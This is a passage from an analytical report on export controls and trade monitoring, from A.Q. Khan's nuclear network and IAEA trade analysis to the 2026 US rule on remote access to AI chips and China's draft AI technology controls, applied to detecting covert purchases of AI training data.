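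UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every state to outlaw the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, and to maintain effective export controls. The United States had proposed it in September 2003, before the BBC China seizure. The resolution applied to countries like Malaysia, which had made no commitment to control exports and which the voluntary supplier groups did not cover.

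The earlier monitoring system for Iraq covered one buyer and required both sides to report each sale. The resolution is not limited to one buyer, but it does not require such paired reports. Albright and Hinderstein expected uneven results because many governments would need help to write and enforce the laws, and some developing countries thought such duties should come from a negotiated treaty. Albright and Hinderstein favoured a treaty with an organisation to check each country's exports.

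The Nuclear Suppliers Group decided in May 2004 that all its members should adopt catch-all controls. Pakistan passed an export control law that September, with prison terms of up to 14 years. According to Lin's *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls*, Pakistan's foreign minister said the law would not apply to past conduct, so it did not affect Khan.

### The designs on the computers

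Khan's network also sold information. Libya received documents on nuclear weapon design in late 2001 or early 2002 and handed them over after it renounced its programme. Much of the material was also in digital form and fitted on one disc. The IAEA reported in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information, including information on centrifuges and weapon design, existed electronically, and called this a matter of serious concern.

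In 2004, Swiss investigators seized paper documents and over 1,000 megabytes of encrypted computer files from the Tinners. They found more weapon designs in the files, but Switzerland had no experts who could assess them, so in 2006 it asked the IAEA for help. The agency looked at the designs and advised the Swiss to contact the United States or the other recognised nuclear powers.

Albright's account of this relies partly on unnamed IAEA officials. American and UN officials separately confirmed that the computers held blueprints for at least two types of weapon, according to Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade*. Pakistan denied that any foreigner had access to its designs. The date of the discovery is less certain, because a diplomat told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Arab News, that the IAEA had known since 2005 that the network was offering a weapon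 design electronically.

The BBC China's cargo had not revealed these files, and the Tinners apparently did not mention them to the CIA even while working for it. Investigators found the files only because they already suspected the family and could search its computers. Training tasks are files too, so a government looking for a secret AI project's tasks might need the same kind of access.

The Swiss cabinet decided on 14 November 2007 to destroy the material, saying this would keep it from terrorists. The IAEA supervised the destruction, and the Swiss president announced it the following May. A diplomat quoted in Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* suspected that the real aim was to hide the Tinners' work for foreign intelligence services. The decision also put the prosecution at risk, because defence lawyers could argue that the lost files would have helped their clients.

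Nobody could be sure that these were the only copies. Investigators reportedly found one of the designs on computers in Bangkok and several other cities, and a senior IAEA official told Albright that other people must have received it. In 2008 it was still uncertain whether Iran or North Korea had received it.

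## Can transaction records reveal a network nobody has reported?

The IAEA set up its trade analysis unit in November 2004, too late to help expose Khan's network. Analysts inside and outside the agency have since searched trade records for covert buyers, but they have mostly started with companies that somebody had already named.

### How the IAEA unit gets its information

The unit brings together everything the IAEA knows about procurement networks. Tarvainen explains that it investigates known networks, looks for unknown ones, and keeps a record of old cases for later analysts. States' declarations are of limited help with this work, because a government with a secret programme won't declare it, and an honest government may not know what passes through its free-trade zones, where controls can be minimal.

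In 2006 the IAEA began an outreach programme to obtain information originating with companies. A company that receives an odd enquiry or turns down an order can tell its government, which may pass the report to the agency in confidence. By the end of 2007 the IAEA had approached about 20 states, and several were sending such reports. Companies have their own reasons to be careful, because a company that supplies a weapons programme risks blacklisting, loss of export privileges and penalties of up to $100 million.

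Reports of refused orders are valuable because customs offices have no record of goods that never left the factory. If three pump makers turned down the same buyer, the outreach files might contain three reports about that buyer.

However, the programme is voluntary. The IAEA's staff once proposed that its governing board ask every member state for information on exports, enquiries and refusals, but the committee considering this could not agree on a recommendation. In 2009 the agency was not regularly receiving the Nuclear Suppliers Group's refusal notices either. A buyer could therefore avoid the unit's attention by approaching companies in countries that did not take part.

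The unit's other main method is to compare states' declarations with public trade records. According to Mead, the analysts monitor uranium and reactor parts regularly but look into dual-use items such as carbon fibre only case by case.

### Why customs codes hide controlled goods

Customs offices classify goods under the Harmonized System, an international scheme with about 5,000 groups of commodities, each with a six-digit code. Export control lists instead define goods by technical performance. An analyst looking for a listed item in trade data must first work out which code an exporter would have used.

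The European Commission's research centre built a tool for this purpose, The Big Table, which the IAEA unit adopted. In *Understanding nuclear trade*, Versino, Cojazzi and Contini illustrate the problem with pressure transducers, which can measure the pressure of uranium hexafluoride in a centrifuge plant. The matching code, 9026.20, covers almost every instrument that measures the pressure of a liquid or gas. The EU adds digits that separate electronic instruments from mechanical ones, but not controlled transducers from ordinary ones. A listed item may also fall under several codes, and a code may cover several listed items.

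Price can narrow the search. Controlled transducers cost about $1,000 each, more than ordinary gauges and less than the most sophisticated instruments. Versino and colleagues took two years of monthly exports to one unnamed country and kept only the entries with an average price between $800 and $1,200. Those entries might justify asking the exporting country what it had sold.

The filter works less well when the statistics combine several shipments. For example, if a country exports ten controlled transducers at $1,000 and 90 ordinary gauges at $50 in the same month, the average price is $145, and the filter removes the entry. Records of individual shipments avoid this problem and may also name the buyer and seller, but only some countries release them.

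Versino, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016–2020*, estimated which codes are worth watching at all. They used this formula:

P(nuclear use, given the code) = P(listed item, given the code) × P(nuclear use, given a listed item).

Suppose one in 100 instruments traded under a code is a controlled transducer, and one in 20 controlled transducers goes to a nuclear plant. Then only one in 2,000 instruments under that code is a controlled transducer going to a nuclear plant. These figures are invented, and the atlas itself relies on experts' rough estimates.

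This exercise left only 17 commodities. Most are nuclear materials, reactor parts or special metals such as beryllium, and neither pressure transducers nor carbon fibre is included. Even the code for isotope-separation machinery received only a "medium" rating. Customs codes are therefore much more useful for tracking uranium and reactor parts than for finding the dual-use machines and components that Iraq bought.

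### Following the suppliers

*Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes a two-year attempt to get around this problem. Two American nonprofits, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), which investigates illicit networks, ran the project to find out whether public trade data alone could reveal new front companies. C4ADS had collected more than 800 million shipment records from ten data providers, and the project used records that named the sender and the recipient.

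The researchers found that screening by product code had little use in identifying new buyers, because the codes were too broad. They looked instead at who traded with whom, in three steps:

1. List the companies in one country that governments or other researchers have already linked to a weapons programme.
2. Find the foreign suppliers that sold to those companies.
3. Find the other companies in the same country that bought from the same suppliers.

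In 2019 C4ADS applied this method to Pakistan. It started with 55 companies that the American and Japanese governments had named as buyers for the country's nuclear programme. Records of 36,000 shipments led it to 3,080 companies that were not on the governments' lists. Most needed further investigation, since a maker of industrial bearings may have hundreds of legitimate customers. Analysts can prioritise companies that share several suppliers with the known buyers, then check business registers, property records and satellite images.

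During the research, the US Commerce Department added to its Entity List at least six of the 3,080 companies that C4ADS considered high-risk, or about 0.2 percent. The other companies are not necessarily innocent, because the government may have lacked evidence against them or had diplomatic reasons not to list them. A listing shows that American officials were suspicious of a company too, though they may have read C4ADS's own 2020 report on Pakistan. It does not prove that the company bought for a weapons programme.

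The method was also slow, so the researchers tried to automate parts of it. Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* (2021) reports from an interview with Arterburn that the wider investigation could take other analysts from hours to years.

The researchers began with company names, which customs forms often record inconsistently. A firm called Big Technology Electronics Co., Ltd. might also appear as "Big Tech Electric", and a search for the correct name would miss those records. They trained a model to compare addresses, goods and trading partners as well as names. It found up to twice as many shipments by companies already on the lists and saved analysts about 200 hours.

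In one weekly batch, this model flagged 46 of 6,179 new shipments. Analysts reviewed the flags in about an hour and judged two of them wrong. This was the easier task of recognising known companies under different spellings. The model performed poorly at finding companies that nobody had named.

### Looking for unusual shipments

To find new companies, the researchers used an autoencoder, a model that compresses a record and then approximately reconstructs it. They trained it on every shipment except those by companies with reported links to a country's weapons programmes. The model learned to reconstruct ordinary trade accurately, so a large error meant that a shipment was unlike most of the training data. Analysts then examined the shipments with the largest errors.

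The model produced 50 leads from 4.3 million rows of data, and the Commerce Department added at least four of the companies to the Entity List during the project. Arterburn and colleagues count at least ten listed companies across this exercise and the Pakistan study, but NTI's *Detecting Proliferation Risks through Public Data* puts the total at "as many as ten".

One lead was a company about 30 minutes from a research laboratory and enrichment plant. Analysts found no trace of its business online or in company registers, but it had imported lathes, ball bearings, heat exchangers, valves and precision measuring devices. It had no recorded trade with any company previously linked to a weapons programme, so the supplier method would have missed it. The Commerce Department later acted against two of its foreign suppliers.

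This is the project's best evidence that transaction records can reveal a buyer nobody has reported. But the product descriptions were too vague to show whether any of the goods were export-controlled, and the company remained a lead for investigators.

The researchers also could not tell how many covert buyers the model missed, because they had no list of all the covert buyers in the data. They could count only the leads that the government later acted on. Some unreported buyers may have been in the training set, since the researchers could exclude only companies that somebody had already linked to a weapons programme. If so, the model would have learned to treat those buyers' shipments as normal.

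### Would covert buyers adapt?

Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, accepts that machine learning proved useful in some limited cases. But he told Physics Today that adversaries who know about the technique could change their behaviour to disguise the signals it relies on. He also worried about the resources it would take, and did not think the study had clearly shown that the benefits outweighed the costs.

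A buyer could defeat the supplier method by setting up a new company and ordering only from suppliers that no known buyer had used. It could try to evade the autoencoder by mixing its sensitive orders with orders for ordinary factory supplies. These precautions might be expensive. Only a few companies make some of the specialised goods, so a buyer that avoided those companies might also have to accept worse parts or wait longer.

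Ernest Moniz, NTI's co-chair and a former US energy secretary, said the tool had "enormous deterrent value". He may be right, but the project did not test deterrence. It measured what the models found in past trade, when covert buyers did not know about the models and had no reason to hide from them.

Arterburn and colleagues acknowledge that governments might restrict access to trade records or publish fewer details. They recommend combining the records with sources that are harder to manipulate, such as satellite images and ship positions, and planned to study countermeasures later. Extra sources would help more against a government that tampered with its customs data than against a new front company that was properly registered and used an ordinary shipping line.

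Lyman's objection about costs still lacks a full answer. The researchers report the hours their tools saved, but not what the whole system would cost to run or how much investigators would spend on unproductive leads.

### How many flags would be right?

The number of wasted investigations depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a market has 2,000 buyers, two of whom are covert, and a test flags 90 percent of covert buyers and 5 percent of honest ones. All the numbers in this example are invented.

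On average the test flags 1.8 covert buyers and 99.9 honest ones, or about 102 in total. Fewer than 2 percent of the flags are right, although the test itself seems quite accurate. In general,

share of flags that are right = covert buyers flagged ÷ all buyers flagged.

Investigators could apply a second test to the flagged companies. If it is equally accurate and independent of the first, it raises the share to about 24 percent. The table also shows the result of a single test in a much smaller market:

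| Market and method | Covert buyers flagged | Honest buyers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 buyers, 2 covert, one test | 1.8 | 99.9 | Under 2% |
| 2,000 buyers, 2 covert, two independent tests | 1.6 | 5.0 | About 24% |
| 50 buyers, 1 covert, one test | 0.9 | 2.5 | About 27% |

The second test also clears some covert buyers, so the two tests together catch 81 percent of them instead of 90 percent.

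The two tests may not be independent, either. If one flags newly registered companies and the other flags companies without a website, many honest start-ups will fail both. Suppose the second test wrongly flags half of the honest companies that failed the first, instead of 5 percent. Then about 50 honest companies fail both tests, and only about 3 percent of the flags are correct.

A single forbidden project is easier to detect in a small market because it makes up a larger share of the buyers. Investigators would also have only three or four companies to question, instead of about a hundred in the larger market.

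But small markets are harder to learn from. The autoencoder learned what normal trade looked like from millions of shipments, whereas 50 AI developers might all buy different things for legitimate reasons. If this raised the share of honest buyers the test wrongly flagged from 5 to 20 percent, only about 8 percent of the flags would be correct.

### Buyers who are not in the records

The 90 percent detection rate applies only to covert buyers that appear in the records. Import records do not show what a company buys from a domestic supplier, and a shipment to a front company in another country may look like that country's trade. A covert AI project might similarly stay out of the records by writing its own training tasks or getting an existing customer to pass on files.

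Suppose a covert project has only a 50 percent chance of appearing in the data. A test that catches 90 percent of the covert buyers it examines would then find the project 45 percent of the time. A perfect test would raise that only to 50 percent, so investigators might gain more from finding new records than from improving the test.

Missing buyers also make it harder to conclude that no forbidden project exists. Officials might initially think there is a 50 percent chance of one, then run the test, investigate every flag and find only honest companies. Their estimate should then fall to about 9 percent if every buyer is in the records, but only to about 35 percent if a project had just a 50 percent chance of appearing in them.

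### What could replace customs records?

Customs offices record goods that cross a border. When a data vendor sends training tasks to a customer over the internet, investigators have no shipment to inspect or customs code to search. They would need records that companies produce for other reasons.

Suppose that a reseller pays a vendor $2 million for 4,000 office tasks on behalf of an undisclosed client:

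| Record | What investigators might learn | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | The vendor, the reseller, the price and perhaps the type of task | The client, and the contents if the invoice says only "data services" |
| Bank payment | Who paid whom, when and how much | What the money bought |
| Tax filing | How much a company spent on outside services in a year | Individual orders |
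| Job advertisement | Which occupations the vendor is recruiting from | The customer, and any work that existing staff can do |

The invoice is the closest match to a shipment record, but like a customs code, it can be too broad to show what was sold. "Data services" could mean a simulated office, a set of labelled medical scans or an ordinary mailing list. Governments could require vendors to use more precise descriptions, but they would then have the same trouble defining categories as the drafters of a control list.

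Bank records are better for finding the client. If an unknown company sends the reseller $2.1 million on Monday, and the reseller pays the vendor $2 million on Wednesday, the first company is probably the client. The vendor cannot see the earlier payment, but the reseller's bank can. The bank may not know what the money was for, so an investigator would also need the invoice. If the reseller had accounts at two banks, each might see only one of the payments.

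Job advertisements would be easiest to obtain because employers publish them. An advertisement for accountants, buyers and office managers to write AI training tasks would suggest that a vendor was preparing material on office work. But it would reveal little about who had ordered the material, and the vendor might be recruiting for several customers at once.

Most of the other records are private. A nonprofit can buy shipment data, as C4ADS did, but it can't normally buy companies' invoices, records of their bank payments, or tax filings. A government would need legal authority to collect and combine them, and a court or parliament might reasonably object to such a broad search for a single forbidden project.

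The supplier method also needs known offenders whose suppliers investigators can trace. C4ADS began with 55 known buyers, but under a new tools-only limit, investigators would have none. They could still look for unusual purchases, but they would have few confirmed cases to check the results against.

### Borrowing from anti-money-laundering rules

Anti-money-laundering rules already require banks and other covered businesses to check who their customers are, monitor transactions and report suspicious activity to a financial intelligence unit (*Becoming Suspicious Across Borders*, 2026). The unit can then combine reports from businesses that know nothing about one another's customers. Companies in the IAEA's outreach programme have no such legal duty to report.

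*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests using this kind of financial intelligence to detect secret AI development. Banks would flag large or unusual purchases of specialised AI hardware, and governments would compare the payments with customs data. As a precedent, it cites a bank's report from the early 2010s that helped uncover an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. It also says evaders would probably hide behind shell companies.

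A short online post from 2026, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, extends the idea beyond banks. ("AML" stands for anti-money laundering.) Its author wants to combine public information about AI infrastructure into a single network of companies and sites, so that investigators could spot hidden data centres or large training runs. The information would include:

- company ownership and the appearance of new shell companies;
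- purchases and shipments of chips, servers and cooling equipment;
- building permits and satellite images;
- electricity and water use;
- job advertisements for data centre staff and programmers.

The author mentions acquaintances from Ukraine who built a tool to search a government procurement website and estimate the country's computing capacity. But the author calls the post's idea "very raw" and says that GPT suggested the data sources, which readers should treat as examples. The post does not estimate how many honest companies the system would flag.

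Both proposals concentrate on hardware and large training runs. That makes sense, because a data centre is hard to hide and needs a continuous supply of electricity. A folder of training tasks is easy to hide and needs no such supply, so of the public sources listed, only the company records and job advertisements seem likely to help reveal its sale.

The reporting duties could be more useful. A tools-only law could require data vendors, like banks under anti-money-laundering rules, to identify each customer and report suspicious orders to a central office, including orders they refused.

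These reports could still miss a buyer that split its purchases among several vendors, since each vendor might see nothing suspicious. To connect the purchases, the central office would need routine reports of every sale, including those that seemed ordinary.

Developers would have good reason to resist that requirement. The office would hold a detailed record of what every developer was training its models to do, and a leak could be very valuable to competitors. Vendors could limit the risk by reporting only the customer, date, price and broad type of task, and keeping the task files. Investigators could then request the files when the pattern of purchases justified it, although they would miss purchases that vendors had described badly.

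The office would also have to decide what counts as suspicious. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* notes that financial monitoring often has no stable definition of suspicious activity in advance. When AI systems do the monitoring, the boundary between normal and suspicious can move as the data and models change. A lawful developer might come under suspicion because other companies changed what they bought, even if its own purchases stayed the same.

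Fixed rules would be easier for companies to understand, but also easier to avoid. If vendors had to report only orders above $1 million, a covert project could place several for $900,000. *BlazingAML* (2026), a paper on detecting money-laundering patterns in networks of payments, says that rule-based methods struggle to keep up with increasingly sophisticated transactions.

Payments between countries are also hard to trace when a government is running or protecting the forbidden project, because it can refuse to share its banks' records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that national intelligence services may be able to gather evidence without that government's cooperation, and that states with weak services could rely on states with stronger ones. The stronger states might be reluctant to share their evidence, as the United States was in Khan's case.

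## How do governments control exports that involve no shipment?

An engineer who emails a centrifuge drawing to a customer abroad has made an intangible transfer, which is an export of know-how, software or help that involves no shipped object. Governments have controlled such transfers for decades, and in autumn 2026 the United States and China both extended their rules further into the AI industry. Rules on intangible transfers are the closest existing model for controlling what data vendors sell, because vendors deliver files and people's time.

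### What counts as an export

Export laws distinguish several ways of passing on knowledge. The table shows how they would treat an engineer at an invented company that makes centrifuge rotors:

| Legal category | What the engineer does | American rules | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Emails the program that guides a rotor-making machine | An export | An export |
| Technology | Emails the rotor drawings, or reads out the dimensions by phone | An export | An export |
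| Technical assistance | Visits the customer's workshop and trains its staff | Controlled if it passes on technology or helps a weapons programme | Controlled if it relates to a listed item and a forbidden use |
| Deemed export | Shows the drawings to a foreign colleague at home | An export to the colleague's country | Usually not an export |
| Limits on citizens | Takes a job in a foreign weapons programme and brings no documents | Forbidden without a licence | Covered only as technical assistance, though some member states go further |

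Technology here means information such as drawings, while software means the program itself. Showing a foreign colleague in the United States the source code of a controlled program counts as an export, but letting them run the finished program does not.

EU and American export rules depend more on who can read a file than on which country the server is in. The EU's dual-use regulation covers transmission by email and telephone, as well as making a file available electronically to someone outside the EU, so a company can export a drawing by giving a foreign customer the password to a shared folder. American rules do not count sending or storing unclassified technology as an export if it is end-to-end encrypted and the sender doesn't deliberately store it in certain countries, such as China or Russia. Giving a foreign customer the key would still be an export.

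For a deemed export, American officials look at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. The Commerce Department applied the same idea in a June 2026 letter to Anthropic that restricted access for the company's foreign employees.

Three American departments run separate export control systems. The Commerce Department controls dual-use items, the State Department controls arms and the know-how behind them, and the Energy Department controls help to foreign nuclear programmes. An American nuclear engineer may therefore need the Energy Department's permission to advise a foreign reactor company, even if nobody suspects the company of making weapons.

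A training environment would fall into more than one category. In the Excel clone that Barber and Denain describe, the imitation spreadsheet and the scorer are software. The reference solutions are information, but they would count as controlled technology only if someone needed them to make or use a listed item. The vendor's accountants provide a service when they rewrite tasks to suit a customer's model. The American and EU lists have no entry for office tasks, so a vendor would mainly face catch-all controls and, if it were American, the limits on citizens.

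### Enforcement without a border check

Customs officers cannot inspect a phone call, so enforcement starts with the exporter's own records. American and EU rules require exporters to keep records for at least five years and produce them on request. EU exporters must be able to show what they exported, how much and to whom, along with the end use and end user if they know them. Auditors can compare these records with other evidence. If a licence lets three named people see a drawing, for example, auditors can check the server's access log for anyone else who opened it.

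Governments also screen people. American employers that sponsor foreign specialists for certain work visas must state whether they need an export licence to share their technology with that person. In Britain, many foreign postgraduates need clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they can study sensitive subjects. Because these checks happen before the person gains access, they can keep out a student with known links to a weapons programme but cannot show what an admitted student later reads in the laboratory.

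After that, officials depend heavily on people reporting what they notice. A colleague may report a suspicious request, as Frits Veerman says he did when Khan asked him for pictures of centrifuges. Companies also report their own mistakes, partly because American officials reduce penalties for those that do.

Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI studied these controls in 2018. They found that governments interpreted the rules on software and technology differently, including the rules on cloud storage, and that intangible transfers were hard to detect. Authorities therefore relied on companies and universities to monitor themselves. Self-monitoring works reasonably well for an honest company that might otherwise break the law by accident, but it is a weak defence against a company that wants to make an illegal transfer, because the company writes its own records.

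It is hard to say how effective the controls are overall. Copying a drawing leaves the original in place, so it is harder to notice than the removal of a machine from a warehouse. Officials can count prosecutions and voluntary reports, but not undetected copies.

### The professor and the drone data

J. Reece Roth was an expert on plasma, or electrically charged gas, at the University of Tennessee. He worked with Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a local company in which he had a stake, on a US Air Force project to steer small military drones with plasma actuators. These devices charge the air over a wing to change how it flows.

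The contract made the project's technical data subject to the State Department's arms rules. Roth's team included a Chinese graduate student, and at first the plan was for an American student to handle the controlled data while the Chinese student worked on other parts. As the two students' work came together, the Chinese student gained access to the data. Roth also gave access to an Iranian student. Giving the two students access was an illegal export even if they never left Tennessee.

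The university's export control officer began asking questions when Roth wanted to bring in the Iranian student. She told Roth the project was under export controls and warned him about taking its data abroad. In May 2006 he went to China to lecture and took project documents with him. While there, he had a paper containing project data emailed to him through a Chinese professor's account. Federal agents examined his computer and papers after he returned.

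Roth argued that the data did not fall under the arms rules because the work was at an early stage and the tests did not involve a finished weapon. In September 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence. The following July, a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The company and one of its physicists had already pleaded guilty.

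An appeals court upheld the convictions in January 2011. It held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the government's list of arms. The officer's warnings were therefore important evidence. Prosecutors also did not have to show that China or Iran had used the data.

This case was easier than most because a military contract specified that the data were controlled and a university official knew who was on the project. A private company may have no such official. If Roth had never raised the Iranian student's role with the university, the emailed paper alone might not have attracted attention.

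A later case is closer to the work of a data vendor. Allen Ho, an American nuclear engineer who consulted for a Chinese state nuclear company, recruited experts in the United States to help it with reactor technology. He paid them for advice without the Energy Department's permission. Ho pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a two-year sentence. The buyer wanted the experts' help itself, much as an AI developer might pay accountants to write tasks. Although the advice involved no shipment, investigators could look for recruitment, contracts and payments.

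### Renting chips in another country

Computing power is harder to fit into these categories. A Chinese developer can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on American-designed chips there, and download the result. The chips stay in the data centre, and the developer never sees their designs. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier US Commerce Department advice that a company selling computing capacity was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Under that advice, renting out the chips was a service that the export rules did not cover.

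On 16 November, the American Bureau of Industry and Security released a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give certain companies a large amount of computing power. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or one of about two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China.

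The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives an estimate from TechCrunch that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Each chip therefore counts for roughly 16,000 units:

750 chips × 16,000 TPP per chip = 12,000,000 TPP.

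WilmerHale considers the threshold low. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing that never took effect in practice, would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a small order without a licence.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre switches from a permitted use to renting out more than the threshold to Chinese companies, the bureau treats the switch as a "transfer" that needs a licence, even if the chips haven't moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the requirement applies even if the chips' present owner had no part in the original export.

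The official text made the rule effective on publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which Morrison Foerster confirms happened on 19 November. Press reports disagree about the timing, and the Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that the rule took effect immediately. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment until 19 January, but the rule applies in the meantime.

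### Who has to identify the customer

Under the rule, a data centre must check who owns its customers, and the supplier must find out how it does this. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the supplier must obtain enough information to show whether people or companies from the restricted countries own or control any of those customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide the information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the supplier can still resolve this warning sign before going ahead.

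This is a much stronger incentive than the ordinary catch-all rules give a seller, because the refusal itself can stop the shipment.

The checks also extend past the data centre's direct customer. Suppose a Singapore company with no Chinese owners rents 2,000 chips in Malaysia and trains a model for a Chinese developer. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company. Holland & Knight quotes the bureau's explanation that this includes customers who train models for such a company, help to train them or provide it with models. The data centre would therefore have to ask the Singapore company whom it is working for.

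A data vendor has the same problem with a reseller. The checks could work better for a data centre operator, because it provides a continuing service. It can monitor a customer's power use and cut the customer off if the answers turn out to be false. A vendor cannot take back a folder of tasks after delivering it.

Buyers could try to stay under the threshold by splitting their use. The rule partly addresses this by adding together "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a single system. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that some experts in its working group thought the threshold might have to be about ten times lower to catch a job divided among ten clusters of chips. They thought officials might also need to compare usage, payments and identities across many accounts, which would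 affect researchers and ordinary companies. Other members thought serious thresholds would still not apply to most lawful users, because frontier training uses far more computing power than routine work.

### An exemption for one kind of tool

As an exception, a supplier needs no licence under the data centre provision if the restricted company uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users. WilmerHale notes that any system that generates new content does not qualify.

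This definition is a small legal example of the distinction a tools-only limit would need. The drafters could describe one narrow tool and exclude systems that do more because ranking products is a single, familiar job. A longer list of permitted tools would be harder to write, and a spreadsheet assistant that writes formulas would not meet this definition.

The exemption depends on a report in which the supplier must name the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks the supplier carried out. A customer could describe its project as a recommender system and then use some of the chips to train an agent. The data centre might notice unusual patterns of use, but they would not appear in the supplier's report. Katten also points out a contradiction in the official text, whose introduction suggests that existing recommender services need a licence after 90 days. Companies therefore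 have reason to check before relying on the exemption.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The rule followed an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to provide computing power to Chinese companies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a Megaspeed executive helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia.

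Officials suspected that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, which would have broken existing rules. They were also concerned that the company rented computing power to Chinese customers, which had seemed legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly cover renting. Data centres in neighbouring countries then grew to meet Chinese demand.

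In the new rule, the bureau maintains that the 2023 wording already covered some rentals. It says a licence was required if a Chinese company bought the chips, even indirectly, or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The article describes the claim as surprising, since many companies had organised their business on the assumption that these rentals didn't need a licence.

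The Korea Times gives the official account of the investigation. Commerce opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. American agents also inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore police and interviewed the executive, Alice Huang, before the Justice Department took over the criminal case. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have been sent elsewhere.

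Investigators used mostly traditional methods because the suspected diversion involved physical servers. They could compare Nvidia's sales with the machines in a building. To investigate the rentals, they would need the data centre's customer accounts and usage records, because a machine count would show the chips where they should be whether the customer was in Singapore or Beijing.

The authorities were slow to act on the evidence they had. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about two years after opening its investigation. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) cites reports that Commerce had paused the inquiry after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the bureau, and that the listing had stalled for months. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions to avoid a dispute with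 China. If so, better records would not have solved the problem, just as they would not have made American governments act sooner against Khan.

The listing came after a political scandal over the relationship between Huang and Nvidia's chief executive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) begins its chronology with a New York Times report of 29 October that American intelligence officials considered Huang a Chinese asset. The allegations against her and Megaspeed remain unproven, and the rule does not depend on them.

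### Whether the rule is lawful

Congress has not expressly given the bureau power over cloud computing. The Remote Access Security Act would do so by extending the 2018 export control law to computing services. Tang and Tran reported in February 2026 that the House of Representatives had passed the bill. The bureau had supported it, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, so WilmerHale doubts that the existing law supports every part of the new rule.

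A data centre that challenged the rule could argue that officials had taken a power they had previously asked Congress for. The bureau's best reply is that it still regulates chips, because its licence requirement applies to sending them or changing their use after they arrive, not to renting out computers in general. American courts usually defer to officials on export controls, but the bureau's reply would be weaker if the chips' owner had imported them lawfully and they had not moved since.

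The Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act when the rule came out. In early December, lawmakers agreed to attach three measures on chips to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but the Act was not among the three she named. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the Act's supporters may have to start again.

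The same legal question would arise for data vendors. A rule restricting chip shipments could not simply be extended to accountants who write tasks, because their work may involve no controlled item. Lawmakers would probably have to regulate the service itself, as Dagher proposes to do through emergency powers.

### China registers exports before deciding which to license

China is drafting its own controls on AI technology. In Announcement 48, released on 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to its catalogue of controlled technologies. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports that China would ban exports of 14 of these and require licences for the other 26. The additions include technologies outside AI, such as gene therapies.

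For large AI models, the draft would control a model's weights, important checkpoints (saved versions from during training), source code, architecture and some training techniques. A model qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model;
- its capability is among the world's leading ten on some recognised measure.

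ChinaTalk says that no released Chinese model had reached the first limit by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four Chinese models had more than two trillion parameters. The third condition is the least predictable, because rankings differ and a model might qualify through a narrow speciality.

These limits are far from the American one. Suppose that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a developer achieves 40 percent of this in practice. Then 750 chips perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and

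training time = total operations ÷ operations per second.

At that rate, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would take about two years, and one of 10²⁶ more than ten. The American limit therefore applies to much smaller projects than China's first condition. The targets also differ, since the American rule covers the machines a developer may use before it has a model, whereas China wants to control what leaves the country once a company has built one.

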